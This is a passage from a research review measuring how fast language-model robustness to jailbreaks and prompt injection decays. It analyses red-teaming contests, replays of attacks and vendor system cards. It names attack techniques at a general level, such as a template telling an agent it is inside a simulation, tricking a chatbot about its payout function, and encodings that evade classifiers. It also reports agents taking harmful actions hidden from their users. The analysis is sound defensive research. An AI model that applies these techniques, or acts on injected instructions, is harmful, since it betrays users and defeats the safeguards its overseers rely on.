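| Attacks from families the developer has not seen | 40% | 32% |

The attack success rate fell by 8 points on the unseen families, which measures general improvement. It fell by 24 points on newly written attacks from the known families, so resistance to those families accounts for another 16. It fell by 36 points on the published attacks themselves, and the remaining 12 are due to memorisation. If the developer reported only the result for the published attacks, success would appear to have fallen by 90 percent, although it fell by only 20 percent for an attacker with an unfamiliar method.

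None of the experiments above measures all three effects on one system. Young's new prompts differ from the public ones in both wording and type, and Xu and colleagues changed the goals but kept the methods.

The evaluator can match the difficulty of the sets by writing extra attacks and choosing among them by how well they work on the old version. The chosen attacks then need a second run on the old version, because some will have succeeded by luck and will do worse next time even if nothing has changed. Published attacks have the same problem, since people tend to publish the ones that worked.

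Randomly splitting one collection of prompts is enough to test whether a system has memorised the published ones. MLCommons has more than 24,000 prompts per language for AILuminate, its general safety benchmark, and divides them between a public practice set and a private test set. If the division is random, the two sets should be equally hard, so a system that does clearly better on the public set has probably memorised its text. This test would not detect a system fitted to the style of the prompts, because that system would do well on both sets.

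Testing a defence's resistance to a family of attacks requires new attacks that use known methods. The evaluator should also put harmless requests into the same formats, to check whether the system refuses anything that looks like a known jailbreak. Maple and colleagues may test for such refusals separately in future versions of their benchmark.

How long resistance to one family of attacks stays useful depends on how quickly attackers move on to other methods. Piet, Chow and colleagues (2025) studied this in *JailbreaksOverTime*, using 3,900 jailbreaks and 19,650 harmless prompts dated from February to December 2023. A detector trained only on the first month's data missed 0.2 percent of jailbreaks at first and 5.5 percent nine months later. Retraining it every week on its own verdicts, without new human labels, cut the share it missed over the whole period from 4 percent to 0.3 percent,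 with one false alarm per 1,000 harmless prompts.

Retraining in this way works only if new jailbreaks resemble the old ones enough for the detector to label them correctly. The retrained detector missed some very different attacks, including computer-generated ones. Piet and colleagues also assumed that attackers were not trying to evade the detector. It would probably become outdated faster if attackers adapted to it.

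General improvement is the hardest effect to measure. Distinguishing a success rate of 16 percent from one of 32 percent takes about 110 independent attacks in each set, but 110 variants of a single new method mainly show how well the system resists that method. The evaluator needs many methods that people invented after the developer finished the system or kept private until the test.

Outsiders rarely know which attacks a developer has already seen. But they can train open models and detectors themselves and leave out whole families of attacks, much as Fomin left out whole collections.

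## Public red-teaming contests

Most attackers in the experiments above were programs. In public contests, hundreds or thousands of people attack the same systems for days or weeks, usually for prize money, and the organisers record every attempt. If a system stays the same while its attackers learn, successful attacks should become more frequent as the contest goes on.

| Contest | Attempts | Successes | What counted as a success |
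|---|---|---|---|
| LLMail-Inject, phase one | 370,724 | About 3,000 (0.8%) | An email gets past the defence and makes an assistant send a set message |
| LLMail-Inject, phase two | 90,916 | About 0.3% | The same, against stronger defences |
| Indirect Prompt Injection Arena | 271,588 | 8,648 (3.2%) | An agent takes a harmful action, usually while hiding it from its user |
| Agent Red Teaming challenge | About 1.8 million | About 62,000 (3.4%) | An agent breaks one of its rules |
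| Freysa | 482 | 1 | A chatbot hands over its prize money |
| Anthropic's public test | Over 300,000 | 4 | One person gets through all eight levels |

These rates can't be used to rank the systems, because each contest counted something different. To learn how robustness decays, we also need to know whether the organisers kept the systems and goals fixed, and how much participants could learn from each other.

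### LLMail-Inject

*LLMail-Inject* (Abdelnabi, Fay and colleagues, 2025) describes a contest that researchers at Microsoft and several research institutes ran on a simulated email assistant. Participants tried to write an email that would make the assistant send a particular message its user had not asked for. In level 1 the assistant summarised the two latest emails, and in level 2 the ten latest. In levels 3 and 4 it searched the mailbox for a topic, so the attacker's email had to appear in the search results. In level 4 the attacker also had to steal a figure from another email.

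The organisers used five defences: a text classifier; a language model judge; TaskTracker, which detects shifts in the assistant's internal activity after it reads an email; Spotlighting, which marks emails as untrusted text; and a combination of all four. They tested each level and defence with two models, Microsoft's Phi-3-medium and OpenAI's GPT-4o-mini, for a total of 40 sub-levels in phase one.

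Participants knew how each defence worked, because the organisers pointed them to the published descriptions. After each submission they learned whether the assistant had retrieved the email, whether a defence had flagged it, whether the assistant had tried to send a message, and whether the address and content were right. They couldn't see the assistant's reply or its hidden instructions. The winner, who worked alone and solved 36 of the 40 sub-levels, said in Microsoft's *Announcing the winners of the Adaptive Prompt Injection Challenge (LLMail-Inject)*, "I would have liked to be able to read the AI's response". Participants learned much less about other teams. A leaderboard showed how many teams had solved each sub-level, but not how they had done it.

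The detectors lowered the success rate from 6.6 percent to 0.8 percent by flagging about 21,400 emails that would otherwise have achieved the goal. The emails that escaped detection were also weaker. Only 4 percent of them made the assistant call its email tool, compared with 19 percent of the flagged ones. Some submissions were harmless emails that participants sent only to see how the defences would react.

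A success rate like this is a poor measure of difficulty because, as Abdelnabi and colleagues point out, teams often worked on one sub-level for a long time and then reused the solution on others. A team might need 500 attempts for its first success and then solve nine more sub-levels with the same email. Its success rate would be 0.2 percent on the first sub-level and 100 percent on the others, even if all ten were equally hard.

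Abdelnabi and colleagues therefore also counted how many submissions each successful team made before its first success on a sub-level. The averages for phase one were:

| Level | Text classifier | TaskTracker | Language-model judge |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 157 | 224 | 677 |
| 2 | 49 | 129 | 225 |
| 3 | 46 | 86 | 518 |
| 4 | 55 | 165 | 535 |

Between levels 1 and 2, the numbers fall by 42 to 69 percent for all three defences. After that they stay near 50 for the classifier, fall and then rise for TaskTracker, and more than double for the judge. If teams took the levels in order and carried lessons forward, the numbers should fall from each level to the next.

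It's hard to say how much of the early fall is due to learning. Level 1 looks easiest, but on GPT-4o-mini a smaller share of teams solved it than solved any other level, so the fall may partly reflect an unusually hard starting point. Participants could also choose the order of the levels. The averages leave out teams that never succeeded, so if weaker teams gave up on the later levels, the averages for those levels would look better than they should. The standard deviation is larger than the average in every cell, which suggests that a few teams with very long searches have a large effect on the averages.

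### A second phase with a blocklist

Phase two opened on March 13, 2025, about five weeks after phase one closed. It offered only levels 1 and 2, in 24 sub-levels. The main addition was a blocklist of earlier attacks. The organisers had a language model paraphrase each blocked sentence, and used the paraphrases to set how similar a new sentence had to be to be blocked. The list should therefore catch rewordings like the model's, but a person who keeps the idea behind an attack and writes a different email may still get past it.

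Participants also knew somewhat more in phase two. Microsoft published the winning teams' strategies in general terms around the time the phase began, and anyone who had played in phase one had their own notes.

The success rate fell from 0.8 to 0.3 percent, and nobody beat the combined defences on GPT-4o-mini. In phase one, 17 percent of the teams that tried that combination on level 4 had solved it. The defenders appear to have gained more from the attack history than the attackers did, but the organisers changed too much at once to credit the blocklist. They also updated the text classifier, gave TaskTracker newer models, rewrote the judge's instructions, told the assistant more firmly to ignore instructions in emails, and stripped special character sequences from the input. The prize money was lower and there were fewer submissions. Abdelnabi and colleagues say they can't separate the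 effects.

The replay of the attacks is more informative because it runs the same detectors on both phases' emails. It covers every email that made the assistant call its email tool, including those that a defence caught at the time.

| Detector | Share of phase-one attacks detected | Share of phase-two attacks detected |
|---|---|---|
| Text-based classifier v1 | 60.4% | 42.5% |
| Text-based classifier v2 | 67.8% | 48.7% |
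| TaskTracker Phi-3 14B | 76.1% | 89.6% |
| TaskTracker Phi-3.5 MoE | 94.9% | 99.1% |
| TaskTracker Phi-4 14B | 88.1% | 99.8% |
| LLM Judge | 99.4% | 96.5% |

Both text classifiers did much worse on the phase-two attacks. The upgraded version scored about 7 points higher than the old one on the phase-one attacks, but its score fell 19 points between phase one and phase two. The judge still caught nearly everything, although the share it missed rose from 0.6 to 3.5 percent. All three versions of TaskTracker caught a larger share of the attacks in phase two than in phase one.

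The attacks got harder for some defences but not for others. The most likely explanation is that participants learned to write emails that read like ordinary office mail. The share of distinct emails that an automated annotator could not classify as attacks or non-attacks rose from 14 percent in phase one to 36 percent in phase two. This disguise defeats a filter based on wording, but it may do little against a detector based on the email's effect on the model.

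The two sets of attacks also went through different selection. In phase two, an email had to overcome firmer instructions before the assistant would call the tool, and the blocklist discouraged attacks similar to earlier successful ones. The phase-one set contained 25,323 attacks, compared with 3,688 in the phase-two set.

Running four detectors together caught 99.8 percent of the phase-one attacks. But when Abdelnabi and colleagues tried a similar combination on 1,000 real emails from Enron, it flagged 10 percent of them, which is too many for a working mailbox.

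The contest's attacks also worked on models that had not taken part. Replayed without further tuning, they succeeded 58 percent of the time on GPT-4o, 47 percent on GPT-5 mini and 23 percent on GPT-5. They succeeded 32 percent of the time on Meta SecAlign, the model trained to ignore planted instructions, while attacks from older static benchmarks succeeded less than 5 percent of the time. The replays were run without the external detectors, so these rates are for the models alone.

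Abdelnabi and colleagues also had GPT-5.4 sort the successful phase-two attacks into 12 families and write 500 new attacks from descriptions of those families. Of these, 90 worked on GPT-5.4-mini and 10 on GPT-5.2, both much newer than any model in the contest. An attacker can therefore make some use of a history without copying text from it. Measuring how much the history helped would require a comparison with the success rate of 500 attacks that GPT-5.4 wrote without the descriptions.

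### Indirect Prompt Injection Arena

LLMail-Inject's organisers changed the defences between phases. In the Indirect Prompt Injection Arena, participants attacked models without any outside filters, which makes the success rate over time easier to interpret. *How Vulnerable Are AI Agents to Indirect Prompt Injections?* (Dziemian, Lin and colleagues, 2026) reports on the contest. The security company Gray Swan AI ran it for three weeks with several AI developers and government institutes. It drew 464 participants and offered $40,000 in prizes.

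The targets were 13 models acting as agents that used tools, wrote code or operated a computer. Participants planted text in something the agent would read, such as a web page or a code comment. They could see the whole conversation up to that point, the exact action they had to cause, and the agent's response to each attempt. They didn't know which model they were attacking, because the organisers gave the models random names that differed between participants. The set-up gave participants no shared record of their attempts.

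Success rates ranged from 0.5 percent of all attempts for Claude Opus 4.5 to 8.5 percent for Gemini 2.5 Pro. Participants could read the response to an attack before deciding whether to submit it for judging, and they submitted only 67,634 of the 271,588 attempts. The overall success rate was 3.2 percent of attempts but 12.8 percent of submissions, so readers comparing contests need to check which measure the organisers used.

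Dziemian and colleagues plotted each model's running total of successes against the number of attempts. The curves are nearly straight, so the success rate stayed roughly constant. If it had doubled halfway through, two thirds of the successes would have fallen in the second half.

I would not read the straight lines as proof that participants learned nothing.

 Several features of the contest would hide learning:

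- Participants could switch models and goals freely. Someone who has mastered an easy goal may move to a harder one, and the success rate then stays level while the person improves.
- The organisers added new scenarios in the second of the two main waves, and what people had learned about the first set may have helped less with the second.
- They removed exact duplicates, meaning identical attacks on the same model and scenario. If ten people had copied a working attack word for word, the data would show one attempt.
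- A small number of skilled people produced a large share of the successes, so the curves may mostly reflect how those people spent their time.

Removing duplicates is reasonable for a benchmark because it stops one prolific copier from dominating the results. But when the goal is to measure decay, it excludes the simplest way to use an attack history, which is to copy a past attack.

Attacks on Gemini 2.5 Pro, Qwen3 VL and Meta SecAlign began to succeed more often somewhere between 4,000 and 9,000 attempts. Dziemian and colleagues suggest that participants had found effective strategies and were reusing them. The success rate against Kimi K2 and DeepSeek V3.1 rose sharply at about the time that reusable templates appeared. The most successful template, which told the agent that it was inside a simulation, worked with minor changes in 21 of the 41 scenarios and on nine models.

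A single participant wrote all 63 attacks based on that template, though the pattern looks like sudden decay, in which one discovery opens many goals at once. The next three templates also came from one participant each, and only the fifth came from several people. The bends therefore seem to show individuals exploiting their own discoveries, and they don't show how quickly a template spreads once others can read it.

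To test how well successful attacks would work again, Dziemian and colleagues reran 2,679 of them on all 13 models and two others. Attacks often failed when repeated on the model where they had first succeeded, though at least half of these repeats worked on the Claude and GPT models. Each attack had been tested only once in the contest, so some of the original successes were partly luck.

How well an attack transferred to other models depended heavily on which model it had already beaten. The 44 attacks that had beaten Claude Opus 4.5 worked between 44 and 81 percent of the time on every other model. Attacks that had beaten Qwen3 VL never worked on Opus 4.5 and worked 1 percent of the time on Claude Sonnet 4.5. Jain and colleagues found the same asymmetry in their much smaller copying test.

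Across the whole collection, the success rate was 53 percent on Qwen3 VL and 2.5 percent on Opus. At least 22 of the roughly 67 successes on Opus came from attacks that people had already found on Opus itself, and without them the rate is at most about 1.7 percent. An attacker who picks from this collection at random therefore gains little against Opus, but one who knows which 44 attacks to pick succeeds at least half the time.

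Gemini 3 Pro came out too late for the contest, but its attacks worked on the new model 16 percent of the time, compared with 45 percent on Gemini 2.5 Pro. Even at the lower rate, an attacker with those attacks would need only about six attempts on average to succeed.

### Agent Red Teaming challenge

Gray Swan AI had run a larger contest from March 8 to April 6, 2025, with the UK AI Security Institute among its sponsors. *Security Challenges in AI Agent Deployment* (Zou, Lin et al., 2025) reports that almost 2,000 people attacked 22 models in 44 scenarios, for $171,800 in prizes. Participants entered some attacks directly into the chat and put others in material that the agent would read. They got feedback in real time and could follow several leaderboards, which rewarded the first success on a target, speed and the total number of successes.

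The published results don't include a success rate over time, and one would be difficult to interpret. The organisers released the scenarios in four weekly waves, with new goals and new agent abilities each week. Indirect attacks succeeded in 27.1 percent of sessions and direct ones in 5.7 percent. If the share of sessions with indirect attacks had risen from 30 to 60 percent between two waves, the overall rate would have gone from about 12 to 19 percent without anyone learning anything. (Rates per session are higher than rates per attempt because one session can contain many attempts.)

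Zou and colleagues warn that adding OpenAI's o3 late in the contest may have inflated the success rate of attacks on it. By then, participants had spent weeks attacking other models and could open with their best attacks. The averages for models present from the start also included everyone's early, clumsy attempts. Two equally resistant models could therefore get different scores because they joined at different times.

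No one has estimated the size of this effect. An organiser could do so by entering the same frozen model twice under different names, once at the start of the contest and once near the end. Few participants would notice, since they didn't know which model they were attacking. The gap between the model's two scores on the same goals would show how much the attackers had improved.

The best evidence from this contest comes from what happened afterwards. Zou and colleagues selected 4,700 successful attacks and replayed them on 19 models. They then measured the share of the 44 goals for which at least one attack worked:

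- With one attack per goal, between 20 and 60 percent of the goals fell, depending on the model.
- With ten, most models failed on nearly all of them.
- With 100, almost every model failed on almost every goal.

In the contest, 3.4 percent of attempts succeeded, so a first attempt from the collection was about 6 to 18 times as likely to work as an average attempt by a contestant. If ten attempts each had an independent 3.4 percent chance of success, a system would withstand all ten 71 percent of the time. Most of these models would almost never withstand ten attacks from the collection.

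This comparison somewhat overstates the value of an attack history. Zou and colleagues used a strict automated judge to choose the attacks, so the collection is cleaner than anything a newcomer would find on a forum. The contest average also includes many exploratory attempts and gives more weight to the goals people attempted most.

Some attacks in the collection were found on the same models used in the replay, and would naturally work well on them. This overlap matters less than it might seem, because the collection holds about 107 attacks per goal, with at most five from any one model, so an attack picked at random would seldom have come from the model under test. The attacks also worked on Gemini 2.5 Pro and o4-mini, which had not been in the contest.

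### Freysa

In both Gray Swan contests, participants mainly learned from their own attempts. Freysa, a game that ran for about a week in November 2024, was much more open. Players paid to message a chatbot that controlled a pot of cryptocurrency and had instructions never to give it away. According to The Block's *Human player outwits Freysa AI agent in $47,000 crypto challenge* (2024), 195 players sent 482 messages before one of them won about $47,000. The first message cost $10, and the price rose 0.78 percent with each message.

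The software developer Willison notes in *0xfreysa/agent* that anyone could read the chatbot's instructions and source code. Players could apparently also read each other's messages. Starlog's *Freysa*, a third-party summary of the project's documentation, describes a single global chat, and The Block quoted one player's failed message. The winner persuaded the chatbot that the function for paying out money was for receiving it, then offered a donation. This approach relied on knowing how the payment function worked, which was in the published material.

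The chatbot could see some of the failed messages too. Starlog says that at least ten earlier user messages stayed in its context. These could have helped it recognise a familiar trick. In experiments by Jain and colleagues, defenders that remembered earlier attempts lost about half as often. The earlier messages could also have confused the chatbot. Either way, the 482 messages were not repeated tests of one unchanging system.

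Of the five contests, Freysa comes closest to having an attack history that everybody could read. The game ended with the first success, on message 482. A single success can't show whether the odds were rising, so the number of attempts doesn't tell us how long robustness lasted. Even if every message had the same chance of winning, this result would be compatible, at the usual 95 percent level, with any chance between about 1 in 19,000 and 1 in 130. Since we can't estimate even a constant rate to within a factor of 100, we can't measure how the rate changed.

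The rising stakes could also have made success more likely, even if nobody had read the earlier messages. By the end a message cost about $450, so people had reason to prepare more carefully than when it cost $10, and the growing prize may have attracted better attackers.

A second game capped the price of a message at $20. The Block's *'Superior intelligence is no longer exclusive to humans'* says that a player won it in a similar way. The similarity is only a hint that the player reused the published solution, because we don't know whether they had studied the first win or how many attempts the second game took.

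### Anthropic's public test

Anthropic's test in February 2025 produced a similar record on a much larger scale. The company invited the public to attack a model protected by the filters described in its *Constitutional Classifiers*. According to VentureBeat's *Anthropic claims new AI security method blocks 95% of jailbreaks*, the test had eight levels, all about chemical weapons, and the challenge was to beat them all with one jailbreak.

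Nobody passed all eight levels in the first five days. The Decoder reported that the first person to do so used more than one jailbreak, and that participants had by then sent about 300,000 messages and spent an estimated 3,700 hours. By the end, four of the 339 active participants had passed all eight levels, and one of them had found a universal jailbreak, according to Learn Anthropic's *Constitutional Classifiers*, a third-party summary.

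The timing of the four passes isn't good evidence that the participants learned from one another. All four came in the last two days of a test that lasted about a week, and the chance of that would be less than 1 percent if passes were equally likely at any time. But working through eight levels takes time, so even people working alone would be expected to finish late. Counting only complete passes also leaves out any steady progress on single levels.

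Like Freysa, the test ended soon after the first big success. It therefore provides some evidence about how long a search for a jailbreak can take, but almost none about how quickly other people would have reused the universal jailbreak. An evaluator who counted complete passes on the fifth day would have reported a success rate of zero.

### How fast robustness fell

Robustness seems to have fallen slowly or not at all during the contests. The Indirect Prompt Injection Arena averaged about 21,000 attempts per model, and for most models the success rate didn't double, which means participants gained less than one useful bit under the earlier theory. MemoAttack, the program with a library of its own past attacks, gained about one bit over several thousand attempts. The contest figure is probably too low because participants could move on to harder goals and the organisers removed exact copies.

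The replays suggest that robustness falls much faster once someone has collected the successful attacks and shared them. Without any gradual learning, an attacker with the Agent Red Teaming collection starts with a 20 to 60 percent chance of success on a typical goal and rarely needs more than ten attempts. For a system exposed to such a collection, when the attacks become available matters more than how many attempts people have made so far.

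This fits the sudden pattern better than the gradual one, but none of the contests shows what happens when thousands of people can read each successful attack as it appears and keep attacking the same unpatched system. Participants in the large contests searched for weeks without a shared record of working attacks, and the replays used a finished record without any further search. Freysa might have combined a shared record with further search if the game had continued after the first win.

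Patching also makes contest results harder to interpret. The attack success rate fell in LLMail-Inject's second phase, but the defenders had the complete record of earlier attacks, while the attackers had only their own notes and a summary of the winners' strategies. The result might have been different if the attackers had also had the full record.

The existing data could still yield a better estimate. The LLMail-Inject records include each submission's time and an anonymous team number, and phase one ran for eight weeks. A researcher could take one sub-level and compare the first 50 submissions of teams that started early with those of teams that started late. Late starters may differ in skill, and they could have learned only from the leaderboard and discussion outside the contest. If they still succeeded sooner, the difference would suggest how much attackers learn even when nobody publishes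 the attacks.

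## What has been observed in deployed systems

Contest organisers mostly leave a system alone while people attack it. Developers of commercial systems adjust their filters when someone reports a jailbreak and replace the model every few months, while attackers go on sharing what they find. A success rate measured in June can therefore differ from January's for two reasons, which may pull in opposite directions:

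change in success rate = (June attackers on the old system − January attackers on the old system) + (June attackers on the new system − June attackers on the old system).

The first bracket is the decay due to attackers' learning, and the second is the effect of the developer's changes. Suppose the published attack success rate was 5 percent in January and 4 percent in June, but June's attackers would succeed 12 percent of the time against January's system. Learning then added 7 points and the developer's changes removed 8, so the published rate fell by only 1 point.

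To separate the two, an evaluator has to attack the January system again in June. Outsiders can seldom do that, because the developer has usually changed or withdrawn that system. A model's name also doesn't reliably identify its version. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) warns that its scores for earlier models may come from later versions than the ones OpenAI tested at launch.

### Hours to find a jailbreak

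The UK AI Security Institute (UK AISI), a government body that stress-tests developers' safeguards, records how long its experts need to find a universal jailbreak. Its December 2025 *Frontier AI Trends Report* compares two leading systems released six months apart. For requests about biological misuse, finding a universal jailbreak took 10 minutes on the first system and more than 7 hours on the second, about 40 times as long. By the time of the report, UK AISI had found universal jailbreaks in every system it had tested.

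The expert spent the 10 minutes on the first system looking up and applying a public attack, while the 7 hours on the second went into inventing one. The second system still seems to have been harder to break, since the experts would presumably have used a known attack if one had worked. But if someone had published the 7-hour attack and the developer had not responded, the next attacker might have needed only 10 minutes there too. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk about UK AISI's work, Davies (2025) calls search time a "pretty rough metric".

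The time experts spend searching measures how much effort it takes to find the first working attack. How long that attack then works for other people depends on whether the finder publishes it, how soon the developer notices, and whether the fix also stops reworded versions. Suppose two systems each take an expert 7 hours to break, and both attacks leak immediately. If one developer blocks the attack within a day and the other takes three months, people who have the attack can use it for about 90 times as long on the second system.

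Search times also vary within a single system. Davies reports about 5 hours for biological misuse and about 10 minutes for other harmful requests on the same model. Across recent models from different providers, the time ranged from about 30 minutes to 5 hours. UK AISI attributes the progress mainly to developers' spending on defences. In data from a public contest, general capability accounted for only about 10 percent of the variation in robustness, so a developer can't rely on a more capable model being harder to break.

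UK AISI had not listed a second Trends Report by late November 2026, but newer figures exist for individual models. According to The Decoder, UK AISI took six hours to develop a universal jailbreak for GPT-5.5 that worked on every malicious cyber request OpenAI had flagged. OpenAI reports in its system card for the next model, GPT-5.6 Sol, that UK AISI found universal jailbreaks for cyber misuse in every round of testing, often within hours.

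These times do not show that progress has stopped. They concern cyber misuse, whereas the 7-hour figure was for biology. Unlike ordinary attackers, the GPT-5.6 testers could also read the safety monitor's reasoning, knew the exact wording of the policy and immediately saw how the filters had labelled each attempt. Richer feedback considerably shortened attacks in Kaneko and Baldwin's experiments.

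The testers are improving as well. OpenAI notes that many of its outside red-teamers build on their knowledge and techniques from one launch to the next, and Davies says that UK AISI's team has responded to each advance in defence with more sophisticated attacks. In February 2026 UK AISI announced an automated technique that generates universal jailbreaks against the best-defended systems. If testers get better but still take as long to find attacks, the systems must have become harder to break.

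### What a patch removes

Developers often patch a system while testers are still attacking it. OpenAI describes this cycle for ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 in 2025: UK AISI probed a prototype, OpenAI strengthened the safeguards, and the testing began again, with meetings about once a week. The developer therefore has the testers' attack history before the public does, and releases a system it has already tuned against those attacks.

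The GPT-5.6 system card gives figures for one such fix. OpenAI used the equivalent of more than 700,000 hours on an A100 graphics processor to search automatically for universal jailbreaks. With blocking switched off, an attacker using the best jailbreak could complete 83 percent of the tasks in CyberGym, a cybersecurity benchmark, almost the same share as for the model without a jailbreak. With the safeguards on, the share was 10 percent at first and zero after OpenAI's fixes.

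That zero applies only to the attack that guided the fixes. OpenAI also worked to reproduce and block the specific jailbreaks UK AISI had reported by launch, but UK AISI expects further testing to find similar ones. After the GPT-5.5 jailbreak, OpenAI updated its safeguards several times, and UK AISI could not verify how well the final version worked.

Some fixes go further than patching a single hole. Anthropic says government testers found two kinds of weakness in its safeguards. The testers got past early classifiers with misleading annotations, and Anthropic patched those holes. They also built a universal jailbreak that encoded harmful exchanges to evade the usual detection, so Anthropic redesigned its safeguards instead of blocking only that exploit. A redesign should make more of the attack history obsolete, much as resetting all three dials does in the earlier lock example.

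Researchers sometimes retest their own attacks after disclosing them. *For Research Purpose Only*, a 2026 paper, reports an attack that its developers tested in May 2026 and later tried on GPT-5.6 Sol. The attack still worked to some extent, but much less well than on the leading models in the first test. Filters in OpenAI's programming interface blocked two rival attacks that rely on very long prompts before they reached the model. Both the model and its surrounding filters had changed since the first test, so the drop can't be attributed to disclosure alone.

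Developers cannot patch an open-weight model that people have already downloaded. An attack that works on such a copy keeps working for as long as someone uses that copy, while the public record of attacks can only grow. Researchers could use these models to measure how attackers learn, without updates affecting the results. The findings might matter little for security, though, because anyone with the weights can easily remove the model's trained refusals, as UK AISI points out.

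### Old prompts on new models

Timm and colleagues adapted public jailbreaks for their AI Security Leaderboard, assuming that exact copies would work less well, but they did not compare the two. They also expected the underlying mechanisms to stay useful. The universal jailbreaks they found for two of the models give this some support, since they were built largely from public techniques.

In *Measuring the Residual Jailbreak Surface of Frontier Large Language Models*, Franco (2026) applied six fixed templates, including text encodings and a familiar role-play, to each of 7,826 harmful requests and tested them on two Anthropic models. The templates' success rate was 0.17 percent on Opus 4.8 and 0.04 percent on Fable 5. Tree search, in which an attacking model keeps rewriting its prompts in response to the target's answers, succeeded on 8.5 and 5.0 percent of the requests, respectively.

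These rates are not quite comparable, because each search involves many prompts. But even if every template success had been on a different request, the templates would have worked on at most 1 percent of the requests to Opus 4.8. The search method, TAP, has been public since late 2023, but it writes new text each time, so developers have no fixed wording to block. Franco's results therefore suggest that a published method can stay useful after published templates have stopped working, but they don't show how long the templates worked.

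0DIN, a company that pays researchers for jailbreaks, counted how many attacks in its catalogue worked on each of three successive models. Hall (2026), in *One Jailbreak Made Headlines. We Already Had 11*, reports 130 on Claude Opus 4.7, 91 on Opus 4.8 and 11 on Fable 5. The 11 worked on the day Fable 5 came out, before anyone had developed new techniques for it. Hall calls the 11 a minimum because Anthropic suspended access to the model within days, which cut the testing short.

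Hall does not give the size of the catalogue or the dates of the counts for the older models. If those counts include attacks that researchers found after release, the comparison overstates how robust Fable 5 is relative to the older models. 0DIN also sells a scanner that tests models against known attacks, so it has a commercial interest in the subject.

Counts like these can fall even if the new model is no more robust. *Identically Trained Language Models Break on Different Jailbreaks*, a 2026 study, tested 3,212 jailbreak prompts on a range of models. Only 4.7 percent of the prompts worked at least nine times in ten on every model, and 6.7 percent worked at most one time in ten on every model. A prompt that worked reliably on one model was least likely to work reliably on another if the two had different base models (the models developers start from before further training).

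Suppose an old and a new model are each vulnerable to 1,000 prompts, and 600 of those prompts work on both. Testing both models with a catalogue compiled on the old one would show a fall from 1,000 successful prompts to 600. The catalogue would not include the 400 prompts that work only on the new model, because nobody has had a reason to collect them yet.

The same selection may affect OpenAI's own comparisons. OpenAI says GPT-6 Astra refuses 91.5 percent of requests in its cyber jailbreak tests, compared with 59 percent for GPT-5.6 Sol. In the Astra system card, OpenAI explains that attacking models wrote its fixed jailbreak prompts to beat past GPT models, so the older models were expected to do worse. Half of the prompts came from an attacker that OpenAI had not used to generate training data. This helps rule out memorisation, but it doesn't remove the older models' disadvantage.

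OpenAI also tested Astra against attackers that adapt over several conversation turns and differ considerably from those used in training. Astra again did better than earlier models, which is stronger evidence of a general improvement.

Attacks can also stay in circulation whether or not they work. *Indirect Prompt Injection in the Wild*, a 2026 study, collected prompt injections from public web pages and tried them on current models. The injections succeeded in 5 of 800 trials on closed-source models and 50 of 1,200 on small models. To find out how long the injections had been online, the researchers looked for archived copies of the pages from 3, 6 and 12 months earlier. The sample included only pages that still contained an injection in October 2025, so it leaves out injections that site owners had removed by then.

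None of these studies tracks published jailbreaks on one deployed system from the day they appeared. Piet and colleagues came closest by using a dated collection of 2023 jailbreaks, but they measured how well a detector kept up with new attacks, not how long the old ones worked. Reliably estimating the half-life of a public jailbreak would require replaying the same prompts every week and recording each change to the system.

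### Updates that make a model weaker

Franco first tested Opus 4.8 and Fable 5, then added Fable 5.1 in a second round some months later. All three models received the same requests through two attack methods, tree search and a single persuasive rewording with no feedback from the target. An attack counted as a success only if at least four of five judge models rated the response harmful.

| | Opus 4.8 | Fable 5 | Fable 5.1 |
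|---|---|---|---|
| Success, both methods together | 5.76% | 2.72% | 8.19% |
| Success, tree search | 8.5% | 5.0% | 8.8% |
| Success, persuasion | 3.0% | 0.4% | 7.6% |
| Share of attempts that drew any response | 91% | 56% | 76% |
| Success among those, tree search | 10.1% | 9.7% | 12.1% |
| Success among those, persuasion | 3.1% | 0.7% | 9.5% |

The attack success rate roughly halved from Opus 4.8 to Fable 5, then tripled with Fable 5.1. Much of Fable 5's advantage under tree search came from how often it returned nothing. When it did respond, it was almost as vulnerable as Opus 4.8. Under persuasion, the differences remain after excluding empty responses, so Fable 5.1 appears to be easier to persuade than Fable 5.

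Public attacks on Fable 5 are unlikely to have caused the rise, because the attack methods stayed the same. However, Franco used a newer attacking model against Fable 5.1, and is more confident in the direction of the change than in its size. One argument for trusting the direction is that a stronger attacker should succeed more often everywhere, yet the success rate of tree search on child-safety requests fell from 10.2 to 5.5 percent. This argument is weaker for persuasion, which depends entirely on how well the attacking model writes. Running the newer attacker against Fable 5 would settle the matter, but Franco has not done so.

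The ranking also depends partly on how many judges must agree. Fable 5 is the most robust of the three under every rule Franco tried. The least robust is Fable 5.1 if at least three judges must agree, and Opus 4.8 if one or two are enough.

Franco and Hall both found Fable 5 more robust than Opus 4.8, but by different amounts. The number of working attacks in 0DIN's catalogue fell by 88 percent, while the success rate of Franco's newly written attacks fell by 53 percent. One would expect a gap in this direction if some of the improvement applied only to known attacks. Hall's shortened test could also explain the gap.

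Timm and colleagues found mixed changes between two versions of Grok. Ten of the expert-built combinations were universal jailbreaks for biological weapons on Grok 4.3, and none were on Grok 4.5. In the other four areas, Grok 4.5 had about as many universal jailbreaks as Grok 4.3 or more, and random search found more on Grok 4.5 overall. An average over all areas would hide the improvement in biology, and testing only biology would not show that the other areas had failed to improve.

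An attack that stopped working after one update may work again after another. OpenAI reran jailbreaks from earlier rounds of testing on Astra to check for this. Attackers have the same reason to keep old attacks and retry them on each new release.

### Attacks that people are saving for later

All of this evidence comes from attacks that someone chose to use or report. *Attackers are not burning their best jailbreaks (yet)*, a blog essay, argues that the strongest attacks may be missing from the record because attackers are saving them for more capable models. Using an attack now makes it easier for the developer to find and patch, and a more capable model would do more valuable work for the attacker.

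The essay turns this trade-off into a small model. An attacker finds a jailbreak and chooses how many months, Δ, to wait before using it. The chance that it still works halves every h months, so it is 2^(−Δ/h). The payoff is 1 unit today and grows by another unit each time model capabilities double, which takes τ months, so it is 1 + Δ/τ. The expected value of waiting is

U(Δ) = 2^(−Δ/h) × (1 + Δ/τ),

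and setting its derivative to zero gives the best delay:

Δ* = max(0, h/ln 2 − τ).

The essay sets τ to 4.3 months, a doubling time that the research organisation METR estimated from the length of software tasks AI models can complete. Waiting is then worthwhile only if the half-life is longer than about 3 months.

| Half-life of the jailbreak | Best delay | Chance it still works then | Expected value, compared with immediate use |
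|---|---|---|---|
| 2 months | None | 100% | 1.0 times |
| 6 months | 4.4 months | 60% | 1.2 times |
| 12 months | 13 months | 47% | 1.9 times |
| 24 months | 30 months | 42% | 3.4 times |

With a half-life of six months, the gain from waiting is only about 20 percent, and an attacker who needs money now or fears arrest would probably not wait. The model also assumes that a jailbreak can be used only once. In practice, an attacker could use it quietly on a few targets and still keep it for later, which might be better than either option in the model. The payoff could also grow faster or slower than the model assumes.

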